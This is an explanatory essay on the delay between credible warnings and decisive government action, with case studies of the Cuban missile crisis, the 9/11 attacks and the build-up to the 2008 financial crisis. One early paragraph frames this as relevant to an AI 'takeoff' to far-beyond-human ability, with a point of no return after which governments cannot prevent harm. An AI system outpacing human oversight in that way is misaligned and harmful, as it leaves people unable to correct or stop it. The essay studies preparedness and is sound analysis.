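# How long governments take to act after the first credible warning of a crisis

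## How the delay between warning and action is measured

How quickly a government appears to respond to a crisis depends on whether the count begins at the first serious warning or when the emergency is plain. Governments have grounded aircraft, rescued banks and sent fleets to sea within days of accepting that a danger was real, but often months, and sometimes years, after the first serious warning. The responses to the attacks of 11 September 2001, the financial crisis of 2008 and the first months of COVID-19 can each look fast or slow for this reason, so any comparison between them depends on where the counting starts and stops.

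The length of the delay matters for artificial intelligence because of what risk researchers call a takeoff, the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. A takeoff is fast if it takes days or weeks and slow if it takes years. During it there may be a point of no return, after which government action can no longer prevent the harm. A government that needs a year to get from warning to action could still act in time during a slow takeoff, but for a fast one it would have to start before the takeoff began.

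### Three dates and two intervals

The first credible warning is the earliest warning that a competent official, knowing only what people knew at the time, had good reason to act on. The trigger is the event or finding after which decision-makers could no longer doubt or ignore the danger. Decisive action is a binding government measure large enough to change the course of the crisis. Meetings, statements and advisories do not count, since a government can produce any number of them while the danger grows undisturbed. The total delay is then a simple sum:

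warning-to-action interval = warning-to-trigger interval + trigger-to-action interval

Splitting the delay at the trigger separates the time when officials could still doubt the danger from the time when they could not. If a government acts on a warning alone, before any trigger, only the total delay can be measured.

Delay is convenient to measure in days, but a count of days is incomplete because some dangers grow while officials deliberate. For these, it helps to know the doubling time, which is how long a growing quantity such as infections takes to double. If the quantity doubles every *d* days, a delay of *t* days multiplies it by 2^(t/d). A twelve-day delay multiplies an outbreak by eight if infections double every four days, and by about 1.3 if they double every thirty.

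### Recognition, decision and implementation

Economists divide the delay into stages according to what the government is doing. In *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability*, Milton Friedman (1948) doubted that a government could steady the economy by adjusting taxes, spending and the money supply as it saw fit, largely because of lags. He identified three lags, which run from the need for action to the recognition of that need, from recognition to action, and from action to its effects.

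For a crisis, it helps to split the middle lag into a decision lag (the time taken to choose a response) and an implementation lag (the time taken to carry it out). Both follow the recognition lag (the time taken to see the danger). Friedman treated decision and implementation as one lag, but he recognised the difference. He pointed out that even if a plan drawn up in advance removes all delay in deciding on a tax change, officials must still inform taxpayers, print forms and give everyone time to adjust. The delay measured here excludes the time between an action and its effects, though that lag can still ruin a policy. Friedman suspected that the measures that can be taken fastest might take longest to work. A central bank can buy securities very promptly, but he expected the results to take longer to appear than those of public spending, which is slow to start. He admitted that much of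 this was conjecture.

Friedman also noted that the recognition lag could be negative, because a government with an accurate forecast could act before the need arose. A good warning makes this possible, but Friedman would not have acted on one, at least in economics, where he thought forecasters' record was so poor that a prompt reading of present conditions was a safer guide. He measured the lag from the need for action, whereas the delay between warning and action starts with the warning, which may come much earlier. A long delay is therefore not a failure in itself. A government that hears of a danger ten years ahead and deals with it in the ninth year has taken a long time to act but has still prevented the harm.

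The two ways of dividing the delay overlap only partly. Recognition usually takes up much of the interval between warning and trigger, but if some officials saw the danger early and failed to persuade others, part of that interval counts as decision. After the trigger, governments choose a response and make whatever preparations a binding order requires. The measured delay ends when the response becomes binding, so it excludes the rest of implementation, such as the months agencies may need to apply a law already in force. Historians can usually date a trigger from the public record, but to date the lags they need minutes, cables and memoranda that show what particular people believed and when.

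### Why the start date is hard to fix

The start of the interval is nearly always in dispute, but the end seldom is, because decisive actions leave a record in laws and orders. Roberta Wohlstetter gave the classic explanation in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), a study of the Japanese attack on the American fleet in December 1941. She distinguished signals, which are evidence of a particular danger, from noise, the irrelevant or misleading evidence around them. In a passage that opens the CIA's *Book review of Pearl Harbor*, by L. B. Kirkpatrick, she wrote that the United States had never had so complete an intelligence picture of an enemy, but no one held all the signals at once. Reports from the Pacific competed in Washington with a much larger flow from Europe. The few people who read the decoded Japanese messages saw them briefly, and each assumed that the others had drawn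 the same conclusion.

Three alerts earlier in 1941, in June, July and October, had not been followed by an attack. A false alarm is a warning that was reasonable when it was given but was not followed by harm. False alarms weaken the response to the next warning. They are hard to identify even afterwards, because a warning that leads a government to prevent the harm can look like a false alarm.

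Pearl Harbor also shows why officials distinguish strategic from tactical warning. A government has strategic warning when it knows that a kind of harm is likely, and tactical warning when it knows when, where and how the harm will come. In the last weeks before the attack, Washington had ample strategic warning and expected a seaborne attack at any moment. But it had no tactical warning of the attack on Pearl Harbor, because none of the final estimates listed Pearl Harbor among the probable targets and nobody knew the date or hour. Counting from strategic warning therefore gives a long delay, while counting from tactical warning gives a short one or none.

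Hindsight makes the sorting even harder because, as Wohlstetter wrote, a signal is "always crystal clear" after the event. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, who names her book as a strong influence in *Judgment and Decision Making*, tested that remark in experiments published in 1975 as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (reprinted 2003). Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and a list of four possible outcomes. One group read only this material. Four other groups also read a sentence that presented one outcome as true, a different outcome for each group, so three of the four received a false report. All the students then estimated the probability of each outcome.

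Fischhoff ran this experiment six times. In all 24 comparisons, students who had read that an outcome occurred thought it had been more likely than students who had read no ending did, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In one run, students who had read no ending put the likelihood of a British victory at 33.8 per cent, while those who had read that the British won put it at 57.2 per cent. The supposed ending also changed which facts students thought were relevant. Students who believed the British had won gave the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" a relevance score of 5.78 out of 7, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.11.

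Fischhoff then asked a new group to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. They still inflated its probability, by 9.2 points on average. Another group, asked to guess the answers of students elsewhere who did not know the outcome, inflated it by 8.7 points. Anyone who reads a government's files after a disaster to judge what its officials should have seen is in the same position. Memory is also unreliable. In another study, Fischhoff had people estimate the chances of various events before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Weeks or months later, they remembered giving higher odds than they actually had to events they believed had happened.

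Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, from 2021, had 890 participants and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. One of the failures, a preprint by Seda and colleagues called *Hindsight Bias* (2025), repeated the second experiment with 431 Brazilians. It found no difference in the main test and a small effect, of 0.12, when all the comparisons were pooled. The other failure, from 2024, is nearly identical in content and wording and may use the same sample. However, Fischhoff's own retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), surveys half a century of evidence for the bias in other settings, including medical diagnosis, patent disputes and the courts. The bias is probably real, though its size in any one setting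 is uncertain. Fischhoff adds that warning people about the bias does not discernibly reduce it, but helping them to reconstruct what they could see at the time might.

### Tests of a credible warning

To date a warning fairly, then, one has to go back to the documents of the day and put the same questions to each case:

1. Did the source have expertise in the matter, or direct access to the facts?
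2. Did the evidence available on that date support the warning? Whatever came to light later has no weight.
3. Did the warning reach someone with the power to act on it?
4. Did it imply an action that the government could feasibly have taken?

A warning can be credible without being certain, and some false alarms easily qualify. The standard also depends on the response. A doubtful warning may justify a cheap step, such as gathering more information, without justifying an expensive or dangerous one.

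### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. The director of Central Intelligence, John McCone, had suspected something similar since the summer. On 10 August, at a meeting with the secretaries of state and defence and other senior officials, he reported a sudden flow of Soviet equipment and personnel into Cuba. Nobody had identified the equipment, but McCone speculated that it might be electronic gear for use against the launch site at Cape Canaveral, or military equipment that included medium-range ballistic missiles. He reported this to President Kennedy on 22 August.

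This chronology comes from McCone's *Soviet MRBMs in Cuba*, a memorandum he wrote on 31 October, after events had proved him right. Fischhoff's work is a reason to treat such a document with care, and McCone may have remembered his warnings as more definite than they were. In a paper of 17 October, reproduced in Teaching American History's *Memorandum for Discussion During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962), he claimed to have predicted the missiles in at least a dozen reports. His own list two weeks later has about ten occasions, and some of those were hunches or questions. The August date has separate support, because the minutes of the meeting on 10 August, as summarised by Scheinkopf in *Church Committee documents on Operation Mongoose*, show McCone raising the possibility of a Soviet missile base.

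McCone's case grew stronger on 29 August, when a U-2 reconnaissance aircraft found crews building sites for anti-aircraft missiles. He was on his honeymoon in France and received the news by cable. According to an *Editorial Note* from the US State Department's Office of the Historian, he reasoned that such a costly defence made sense only if it was meant to protect and hide ballistic missiles. The CIA's Board of National Estimates, which wrote the formal assessments, disagreed. It had considered the possibility of a missile base on 15 August and thought, according to another *Editorial Note* from the same office, that a base would add little to the weight of a Soviet attack. On 19 September it concluded that putting such missiles in Cuba would be incompatible with Soviet policy.

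A U-2 photographed western Cuba on 14 October. The photographs showed what appeared to be medium-range missiles in two areas about 50 nautical miles from Havana, according to the intelligence memorandum reprinted in Alpha History's *Probable Soviet MRBM sites in Cuba*. Kennedy and his advisers deliberated in secret from 16 October. On 22 October, in a speech quoted in The Wilson Quarterly's *Cuban Missile Crisis* (1982), Kennedy announced that he had ordered a naval blockade, which he called a "strict quarantine".

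The order was binding and it changed the course of the crisis, so the delay ends on 22 October. The government acted 8 days after the photographs and 73 days after McCone's first suspicion. The choice of start date changes the result ninefold, and other start dates are possible. For example, in its own review of the crisis, the CIA (1962) mentioned a single intercepted message of 11 April to a Russian in Cuba who had earlier been at a Soviet missile test range.

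| Possible start (1962) | What had happened | Days to 22 October |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | Intercept of one personal message | 194 |
| 10 August | McCone raises the possibility of missiles | 73 |
| 29 August | U-2 finds anti-aircraft sites | 54 |
| 14 October | U-2 photographs the missile sites | 8 |
| 16 October | Kennedy and his advisers begin to deliberate | 6 |

The April message fails the test of evidence because analysts did not think it solid at the time. It looks like a signal now only because everyone knows the outcome. McCone's warning of 10 August reached the right people and implied a feasible action, which was to fly more reconnaissance. It does less well on evidence, since he was offering two guesses about unidentified cargo. A strict judge might start the count on 29 August instead, when photographs supported his reasoning, but 46 of the 54 days from then still fall before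 the trigger. The test of expertise is inconclusive on either date, because McCone ran the agency but the specialists in Soviet policy disagreed with him. An official who read both warnings in September had no grounds for a blockade but did have good reason to want another look at the island.

Kirkpatrick, reviewing Wohlstetter's book, thought her conclusions too gloomy for his own day because the United States had since built the system for unified estimates that it lacked in 1941. That system produced the September estimate. It had brought the signals together, but the analysts still misread them.

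### Delay and deliberate waiting

Officials' own decisions caused part of the 65-day delay. On 10 September, with McCone still away, his deputy proposed a U-2 flight around most of the eastern coast. Secretary of State Dean Rusk feared for the aircraft, because one U-2 had recently violated Soviet airspace over Sakhalin and the Chinese Nationalists had just lost another. Officials at the meeting instead agreed on four less risky flights, which kept to the edges of the island or crossed only small parts of it. The secretary of defence put off low-level flights until the results of those four were in. On 4 October McCone protested that nobody had photographed the centre of the island or its western end for over a month. Five days later the same group of officials agreed to the flight that found the missiles.

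A decision not to act is considered, rather than mere delay, when officials have the warning in front of them and weigh the risks of acting against the risks of waiting. The meeting of 10 September partly meets this definition. The officials weighed a real risk to the aircraft, but according to McCone's second-hand account, the proposed flight was meant to establish how many anti-aircraft sites there were. If he was right, they weighed that risk against a much less important finding than the discovery of ballistic missiles.

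Waiting can be the right choice. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, a decision analysis that revisits Pearl Harbor, treats a warning as a gamble. An analyst with a few signals can raise the alarm now or hold back until more is known, and the better course depends partly on how fast the situation is moving. Friedman's lags are another reason to wait, since a measure that takes effect after conditions have changed can make matters worse. The economist Thomas Schelling saw a danger in waiting. In his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), he wrote of people's inability to rise to the occasion until they are sure it is the occasion, by which time it is usually too late.

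Deliberate waiting still counts towards the interval because the danger continues while officials deliberate, but it affects how their response is judged. Between 16 and 22 October, Kennedy's advisers considered a surprise air attack, an invasion, a blockade and diplomacy. Commentary's *The Missiles of October* recounts that they soon ruled out the attack and the invasion, partly because these were impractical and partly because Robert Kennedy thought an air strike would be a Pearl Harbor in reverse. An air strike ordered on the first day would have shortened the interval by most of a week but might have started a war.

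## Warnings before the attacks of 11 September 2001

On the morning of 11 September 2001, 19 members of al Qaeda, Usama Bin Ladin's Islamist network, hijacked four airliners in the eastern United States. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in a field in Pennsylvania. Nearly 3,000 people died. The attack was both the first proof of the danger and the trigger, so the warning-to-trigger interval is also all the time the government had to prevent it. In 1962, by contrast, Kennedy had proof while he could still act on it, because American aircraft photographed the missiles in Cuba before anyone could fire them.

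The 9/11 Commission produced the main record of how long the US government took to act on warnings before the attacks. Congress and President George W. Bush set up the bipartisan inquiry in 2002. Its members and staff read classified files, interviewed officials from the Clinton and Bush administrations, and reported in July 2004.

### From the 1998 brief to August 2001

American intelligence agencies gave a broad strategic warning of terrorist attacks inside the country as early as July 1995. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Foresight — and Hindsight*, that month's National Intelligence Estimate predicted that the danger would grow over several years and listed the White House, the Capitol, Wall Street and civil aviation among the vulnerable points.

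A narrower warning came on 4 December 1998, four months after al Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. President Clinton received the CIA's *Bin Ladin Preparing to Hijack US Aircraft and Other Attacks* (1998), an item in his daily intelligence summary, the President's Daily Brief. Analysts wrote that Bin Ladin and his allies were preparing attacks in the United States, perhaps including a hijacking to free Omar Abdel Rahman, a cleric in an American prison, and two other men. One source said that the hijacking might come before Ramadan began on 20 December, and that two members of the team had evaded security checks in a trial run at a New York airport. On the day the CIA prepared the brief, its director, George Tenet, wrote in a memo to the intelligence agencies that "we are at war", according to HeraldNet's *Report told of al-Qaida hijacking plot in 1998*.

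No hijacking followed in December 1998. The plan the sources described was also a familiar type, in which hijackers keep the passengers alive to bargain. Intelligence staff at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, did consider that year whether al Qaeda might fly a jet into an American landmark. According to The Smoking Gun's *FAA Warned Of Al Qaeda Hijack In 1998*, they thought such an attack was unlikely and would be a last resort.

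Richard Clarke coordinated counterterrorism on the staff of the National Security Council (NSC) under Presidents Clinton and Bush. On 25 January 2001, five days after Bush took office, Clarke sent a memorandum to the new national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, and attached a strategy paper from December 2000. In it, he and his staff proposed reducing al Qaeda to a remnant over three to five years through covert aid to its enemies in Afghanistan and Uzbekistan, flights by the new Predator drone, and military strikes. Clarke asked for an urgent meeting of the Principals Committee, where cabinet members settle security policy, to decide whether al Qaeda was a major threat or a modest one that alarmists had exaggerated.

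Rice did not reply directly, and the principals did not meet on al Qaeda until 4 September, 222 days later, according to the 9/11 Commission's *From Threat to Threat* (2004). She wanted a policy that also covered Afghanistan and Pakistan, so in the meantime the principals' deputies worked on one. They discussed al Qaeda in March and April, saw a draft presidential directive in June, and on 10 September agreed on a three-phase strategy towards the Taliban, the Afghan rulers who sheltered Bin Ladin. Clarke thought the June draft was essentially his own December proposal. Much of this delay was decision lag, in Friedman's terms. CIA officials told the deputies in April that al Qaeda was the most dangerous group the country faced, and nobody seems to have disputed it, but the deputies did not agree on a response until the day before the attack.

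While the deputies met, threat reports increased. Bush's daily briefs contained more than 40 articles related to Bin Ladin between his inauguration and 10 September, according to the 9/11 Commission's *The System Was Blinking Red*, whose title comes from Tenet's description of that summer. On 16 May officials learned that an anonymous caller had told a US embassy about a planned attack in the United States with "high explosives", but nobody could corroborate the claim. On 12 June the CIA reported that Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, later identified as the planner of the September attacks, was recruiting people to travel to the United States and join colleagues already there. On 28 June Clarke wrote to Rice that he and analysts at four agencies thought a major attack or series of attacks was likely in July.

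The Fourth of July holiday passed quietly. In the middle of the month, new reports indicated that Bin Ladin had delayed his plans, perhaps by two months, and on 27 July Clarke told Rice that the spike in reporting was over, though he urged her to keep readiness high. A two-month delay would have meant mid-September, but nobody then had grounds to single out that report. Some officials doubted the threat reporting as a whole. The deputy secretary of defence, Paul Wolfowitz, questioned whether it was convincing, and one suspicion was that Bin Ladin was testing American reactions.

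Also in July, an FBI agent in Phoenix, Arizona, wrote to headquarters about the "inordinate number" of people of interest to investigators who were attending flight schools in his state. He suspected that Bin Ladin was sending them. He suggested that the FBI list the country's flight schools, contact them, discuss his theory with the intelligence agencies and seek authority to obtain visa information on applicants. These steps were inexpensive and feasible, but no manager at headquarters saw the memo before the attack. The agent was thinking of bombs on board, as in the destruction of Pan Am Flight 103 over Scotland in 1988, not suicide pilots.

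Bush had asked his briefers several times whether any of the threats pointed to the United States. CIA analysts responded with a brief titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US", which he received on 6 August. It was the 36th item that year on Bin Ladin or al Qaeda and the first about an attack in the United States. Much of the material was old, including television interviews from 1997 and 1998 and the uncorroborated report of a hijacking plot to free Abdel Rahman. But the analysts also cited FBI evidence of suspicious activity "consistent with preparations for hijackings or other types of attacks" and noted about 70 full FBI investigations with some connection to Bin Ladin. Bush told the 9/11 Commission that he considered the brief historical and was heartened by the 70 investigations. Neither Clarke's interagency group nor any other NSC body met to discuss the brief. The Commission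 found no indication that the president and his top advisers discussed the possibility of an attack inside the United States again before 11 September.

On 15 August the FBI's Minneapolis office opened a case on Zacarias Moussaoui, a French citizen who knew little about flying but wanted to learn to "take off and land" a Boeing 747. Immigration officers arrested him because he had overstayed his visa. The case agent suspected a hijacking plot and wanted to search Moussaoui's laptop, but this required a special intelligence warrant, and headquarters did not think the evidence tied him to a foreign power, as the law required for such a warrant. In an argument over the application, a Minneapolis supervisor said he was trying to stop someone from crashing a plane into the World Trade Center, and the agent at headquarters replied that this was not going to happen. On 23 August Tenet received a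 briefing on the case titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". He saw no link to al Qaeda, regarded the case as the FBI's and did not raise it with the White House.

### The search for Khalid al Mihdhar

The agencies also had the names of two future hijackers. In January 2000 the CIA followed Khalid al Mihdhar to a gathering of suspected al Qaeda members in Kuala Lumpur and then lost him in Bangkok. Officers there reported in early March that one of his companions, Nawaf al Hazmi, had flown on to Los Angeles on 15 January. Mihdhar had been on the same flight. The CIA knew by then that both men had held American visas, but the 9/11 Commission found that the agency told nobody outside its Counterterrorist Center about their travel and did not put them on the State Department's watchlist. Mihdhar left the United States in June 2000. He obtained a new visa a year later and flew to New York on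 4 July 2001.

By then a CIA official on loan to the FBI had begun to wonder about the Kuala Lumpur gathering. He asked an FBI analyst on loan to the CIA to reread the files in her free time. The 9/11 Commission, which calls the analyst "Mary", set out what happened next almost day by day:

- 24 July: Mary finds a cable reporting that Mihdhar has an American visa.
- 21 August: She finds the cable of March 2000 on Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles and grasps at once what it means.
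- 22 August: The immigration service tells her and a colleague, "Jane", that Mihdhar entered the country on 4 July.
- 23 August: Jane drafts a request for the FBI's New York office to find him.
- 24 August: Both men's names go on the watchlist.
- 28 August: Jane sends the request. She marks it "Routine", which allows 30 days for a reply.
- 11 September: The New York agent on the case sends a request for help to Los Angeles.

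The watchlist was meant to alert embassies and border posts, but the two men were already inside the country. The request set a deadline of 27 September, 16 days after the attack. It went to a single agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. He opened the case a few days after receiving it, and checked New York records and the hotel that Mihdhar had named on his entry form.

A more experienced agent, who was investigating al Qaeda's October 2000 bombing of the destroyer USS *Cole* in Yemen, had recognised the importance of the request and asked to take part. Jane told him he could not because of the "wall", a set of rules separating intelligence from criminal investigations. He wrote back angrily that "someday someone will die". The Commission concluded that Jane had misread the rules and that the agent could have searched for Mihdhar as part of the *Cole* case, using all the information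 the FBI had.

The request left headquarters seven days after the discovery of the cable and 14 days before the attack. The cable had been in the CIA's files for more than 17 months when it was discovered. Several people in the Bin Ladin unit had opened it when it arrived, but the officer who had followed the Kuala Lumpur meeting had moved on to other work. In the final weeks, the people who handled the lead knew that Mihdhar was dangerous and probably in the country, but none of them connected the search with the threats that had alarmed Tenet all summer. No senior official at either agency appears to have heard about the search.

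### Embassies closed abroad, no orders at home

Abroad, the US government acted quickly and sometimes drastically on the same summer's warnings. On 21 June the military command for the Middle East put American troops in six countries on their highest level of protection. The Fifth Fleet left its port in Bahrain, the Marines halted an exercise in Jordan, and the State Department closed the embassy in Yemen. The CIA pressed foreign services to break up al Qaeda cells, an effort that eventually involved 20 countries. The 9/11 Commission thought the arrests had possibly disrupted terrorist operations in the Gulf and Italy and perhaps averted attacks on two or three embassies.

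On 2 July the FBI asked federal and local agencies for "extreme vigilance" but suggested no specific action, and said it had no credible information about an attack in the United States. On 5 July Clarke met officials from the FAA, the immigration service, the Coast Guard and other agencies. Those present remembered being told not to spread what they heard, and took this to mean that they could not send advisories to the field. An NSC official recalled a looser instruction to do what they could within the rules on secrecy. The immigration service's representative asked for a summary that she could share with field offices but never received one. On 19 July the acting head of the FBI, Thomas Pickard, told his field offices to have teams ready to collect evidence if an attack came, but did not tell them to look for a plot.

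The FAA had the legal power to order new security measures, but none of the few orders it issued in the summer of 2001 tightened checks at airports or on aircraft. It gave airlines a CD-ROM on the growing threat, in which it mentioned suicide hijackings but added that "fortunately" no group seemed to be considering them.

The Commission offered two explanations for the contrast. First, the specific reports concerned targets overseas. When a report gave no location, officials presumed the target was foreign, although they never ruled out an American one. Second, agencies abroad had dealt with such threats before and had what Clarke's deputy, Roger Cressey, called a "playbook". Domestic agencies had no plan, and nobody told them to write one. Rice and her deputy, Stephen Hadley, did not think coordinating domestic agencies was their job. Rice understood the FBI had told its 56 field offices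 to step up surveillance of suspected terrorists, but the FBI could find no record of such an order. Attorney General John Ashcroft assumed the FBI was doing what it should and did not ask whether it was.

It is hard to say how much specific threats and existing plans each contributed, because the places with specific threats were also the places with plans. The Yemen embassy closed quickly after a threat against that building, which suggests that detail mattered a great deal. But a plan can work without a named target. The military moved troops and ships in several countries at once in response to reports that gave no exact place, because raising the level of protection was a standard step that a commander could order. No domestic agency had a comparable step ready beyond asking people to be vigilant.

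### The millennium alert of December 1999

Eighteen months earlier, the US government had mobilised at home as well. On 30 November 1999 Jordanian intelligence intercepted a call in which Abu Zubaydah, an ally of Bin Ladin, told a Palestinian extremist that "the time for training is over". The police arrested the extremist and 15 others, and found 71 drums of acid under a rented house in Amman. The group had planned to attack a hotel, two Christian holy sites and border crossings when they were full of tourists. The CIA warned Washington that this was probably one of several plots for the turn of the millennium.

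The Principals Committee met on the night of 8 December, eight days after the call. According to the 9/11 Commission, Tenet spoke to 20 foreign intelligence chiefs, and security services arrested suspects or disrupted their activities in eight countries. On 14 December customs officers at Port Angeles, in Washington state, stopped Ahmed Ressam, an Algerian who had arrived by ferry from Canada with explosives in the boot of his car. He intended to bomb Los Angeles airport. After his arrest the FBI sought a record number of special wiretaps, Clarke's group met every day, and FBI officials, who usually kept their investigations to themselves, briefed cabinet members in person.

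The 1999 alert is the closest to a fair comparison with the summer of 2001, since many of the same people handled both. In 1999 they had arrests, a deadline and a car carrying explosives, and two of the men held over the Jordanian plot had lived in the United States. In 2001 they had more reports but no evidence as solid. Clarke had also taken matters straight to the principals under Clinton, but Rice had him report through their deputies, which he feared would slow decisions.

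Luck, however, played a large part in the result. The Commission found that the national alert apparently played no role in Ressam's arrest. The inspector who referred him for a closer search credited her training and experience. On 3 January 2000, al Qaeda tried to blow up an American destroyer, USS *The Sullivans*, in the port of Aden. The government did not know about the attempt, which failed because the attackers' overloaded boat sank. The alert prevented some attacks and missed others, so it shows that warnings could lead to fast action, but not that fast action was enough.

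Its effects also faded. Clarke's staff concluded in January 2000 that only a "chance discovery" had prevented a bombing. On 10 March the principals agreed to give the CIA more money, crack down on terrorist organisations in the United States and tighten immigration enforcement, but the changes at the border were only beginning eighteen months later.

### Measures after the attack

Air traffic staff heard a hijacker's voice on their frequency at about 8:25 on the morning of 11 September, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sept. 11, Minute by Minute*. The first plane hit the World Trade Center at 8:46. Within an hour, the FAA ordered all civilian aircraft to land, which it had never done before. Other binding measures followed over the next ten weeks.

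| Measure | Date (2001) | Days after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| FAA orders all civilian aircraft to land | 11 September | 0 |
| Bush signs Congress's authorisation of military force | 18 September | 7 |
| Bush signs the law on financial aid to airlines | 22 September | 11 |
| Strikes on Afghanistan begin | 7 October | 26 |
| Bush signs the Patriot Act, which removes the "wall" | 26 October | 45 |
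| Bush signs the law creating a federal aviation security agency | 19 November | 69 |

Officials could have taken several of these steps months or years earlier. On 12 September the FAA announced longer check-in times, more guards, random searches and an end to kerbside baggage check-in (PBS, 2001). When the airspace reopened the next morning, airports could use it only if they met security standards that officials had just improvised. The FAA would not have needed a new law to impose these measures in July. Passenger screening, however, was still the airlines' responsibility under FAA rules (9/11 Commission, 2004), and became a federal task only under the November law.

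American policy toward Pakistan changed just as abruptly after the attacks. American officials had pressed Pakistan since early 2000 to use its influence over the Taliban. Clinton told the Commission that he had offered General Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's leader, "the moon" in exchange for help. In June 2001 Clarke urged Hadley, without success, to make the demands of Pakistan that Washington would surely make after an attack, rather than wait for one. On 13 September, according to the 9/11 Commission's *Wartime*, Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage gave Pakistani officials a list of seven demands, including the use of Pakistan's airspace and an end to fuel shipments to the Taliban. Secretary of State Colin Powell announced that afternoon that Musharraf had agreed to all of them.

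The war took longer because the armed forces had no ready plan for it. General Tommy Franks, who commanded American forces in the region, told the Commission that the existing options did not amount to a plan to eliminate al Qaeda in Afghanistan. Still, the plan that Bush considered on the weekend after the attack built on work that the Pentagon had begun in November 2000. The deputies also returned to their earlier draft directive on al Qaeda on the evening of the attack, and Bush signed a much wider version on 25 October, when the war was already under way.

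### The length of the interval

The order to land counts as decisive because it was binding and closed the skies to any further hijackers, so the interval from trigger to action was less than a day. It came too late for the people on the four planes and in the buildings. If only a measure against al Qaeda itself counts as decisive, the interval ends on 7 October and every total grows by 26 days. Either way, nearly all the delay came before the trigger.

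The government had about 33 months to act before 11 September if counted from the brief of December 1998, 229 days from Clarke's memorandum of 25 January 2001, and 36 days from the brief of 6 August. The longest period is 28 times the shortest. All three warnings came from experts and reached the White House, so they clearly meet two of the tests of a credible warning. They differ more in their evidence and in the action they requested.

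The 1998 brief is the most specific about hijacking, but it relied on only a few sources, and analysts had still not corroborated its central claim in August 2001. The brief justified extra checks at New York airports in December 1998, and perhaps little more. The August 2001 brief gave Bush a reason to ask the FBI what its 70 investigations had found, but it contained little that Clarke had not already told Rice. Clarke's January 2001 memorandum is the best starting point for measuring how long the government took to act. By then al Qaeda had bombed two embassies and a warship, Clarke knew of supporters inside the United States, and he was asking for a decision that the principals could have taken at their next meeting.

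Even so, a prompt decision in January might not have saved anyone in September. Clarke's strategy was meant to take three to five years, and the first of the future hijackers had arrived in the United States a year before he sent it. In one sense, the delay began before the memorandum, because a programme that takes years to work has to start years before the attack, when the evidence for it is weaker.

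### Time, place and method

Defenders of the officials of 2001 argue that no warning was specific enough to act on. The 9/11 Commission conceded much of this. It found that the summer's reports contained few details of "time, place, method, or target", that most concerned targets overseas, and that nobody could say for certain whether they related to the September plot.

Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, thought the missed opportunities were a product of hindsight, and that it is almost impossible to take effective action against something that has never happened. He made the argument in a 2004 review of the Commission's report, quoted in Memex's *Richard Posner on the 9/11 Commission Report*. Nobody had hijacked an American airliner since 1986. Months before the attack, the head of a Pentagon agency that deals with threats from weapons of mass destruction had written that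 the country had "pretty much nailed" the problem of hijackings and bombs on aircraft. Posner argued that travellers at the time would have resented the cost and queues of tighter security, and that anyone who proposed expensive defences against suicide pilots would have seemed mad.

The events of September support him in part. Musharraf gave way in an afternoon because the attack had changed what the United States was prepared to do, not because Armitage had a better argument. Bush told the Commission that before the attack there had been an appetite for killing Bin Ladin but not for war, and that many people would have seen an invasion of Afghanistan as an extreme act of unilateralism.

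But Posner's argument is about costly measures for the whole country, and the leads of late August required no such measures. The FBI had the names of Mihdhar and Hazmi, which both men were using openly, and a good reason to question them about the *Cole*. It could look for them without foreseeing that anyone would fly an airliner into a building. The 9/11 Commission thought that more agents and a different approach might have found them, with luck as well as skill, and that officers could then have held them for immigration violations or as material witnesses. Their detention alone could have derailed the plot. Some readers did not accept this judgement about what might have happened. In his essay *The 9/11 Commission Report*, Falkenrath (2004), a former White House official, praised the Commission's history but objected that it never explained how different policies could have prevented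 the attacks.

Moussaoui's case is less speculative, at least as far as the warrant is concerned. The British authorities received the FBI's request for information about him on 21 August and handled it as one routine inquiry among many. The FBI asked again after the attack. On 13 September the British obtained intelligence that Moussaoui had been in an al Qaeda training camp, and they passed it on the same day. Ressam, the man with the explosives at Port Angeles, had seen Moussaoui in the Afghan camps. He had been cooperating with investigators since May 2001, but the FBI learned only after the attack that he could identify Moussaoui. The Commission believed that either the British intelligence or Ressam's identification would have ended the dispute over the laptop.

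## Warnings before the financial crisis of 2008

The US government had much more notice of the financial crisis of 2008 than of the attacks of 2001. American house prices peaked in the spring of 2006, mortgage lenders began to fail the following winter, and credit markets seized up in August 2007. The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy more than a year later, on 15 September 2008, and the panic that followed turned a mild recession into the worst since the 1930s. Officials had watched the damage build up, but for most of that time they treated each failure as a separate problem.

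### From house prices to bank failures

A subprime mortgage is a home loan to someone with a poor credit record. During the boom, lenders sold most of these loans to investment banks, which pooled thousands of them and sold investors claims on the borrowers' payments. This process, called securitisation, gave the original lender little reason to care whether a loan was sound. Few loans went bad while prices rose, because a borrower in difficulty could sell the house or take out a new loan against it. An index of American house prices in *Credit Expansion*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's official report, doubled from 100 in January 2000 to 201 in April 2006, then fell to 145 by August 2010. As prices fell, struggling borrowers could no longer sell or refinance, and the securities built on their loans lost value. Many of the firms holding those securities had very little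 capital. According to the Commission, the five big investment banks had, by one measure, as little as one dollar of capital for every 40 dollars of assets, so a fall of less than 3 per cent in asset values could wipe them out. They also relied on loans they had to renew every day. Bear Stearns, one of the five, was borrowing as much as $70 billion overnight at the end of 2007. Lenders could not tell which firms held the worst securities, so they began to refuse all of them, and a firm that could not renew its loans could collapse within days.

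### Warnings about lenders, 2000 to 2004

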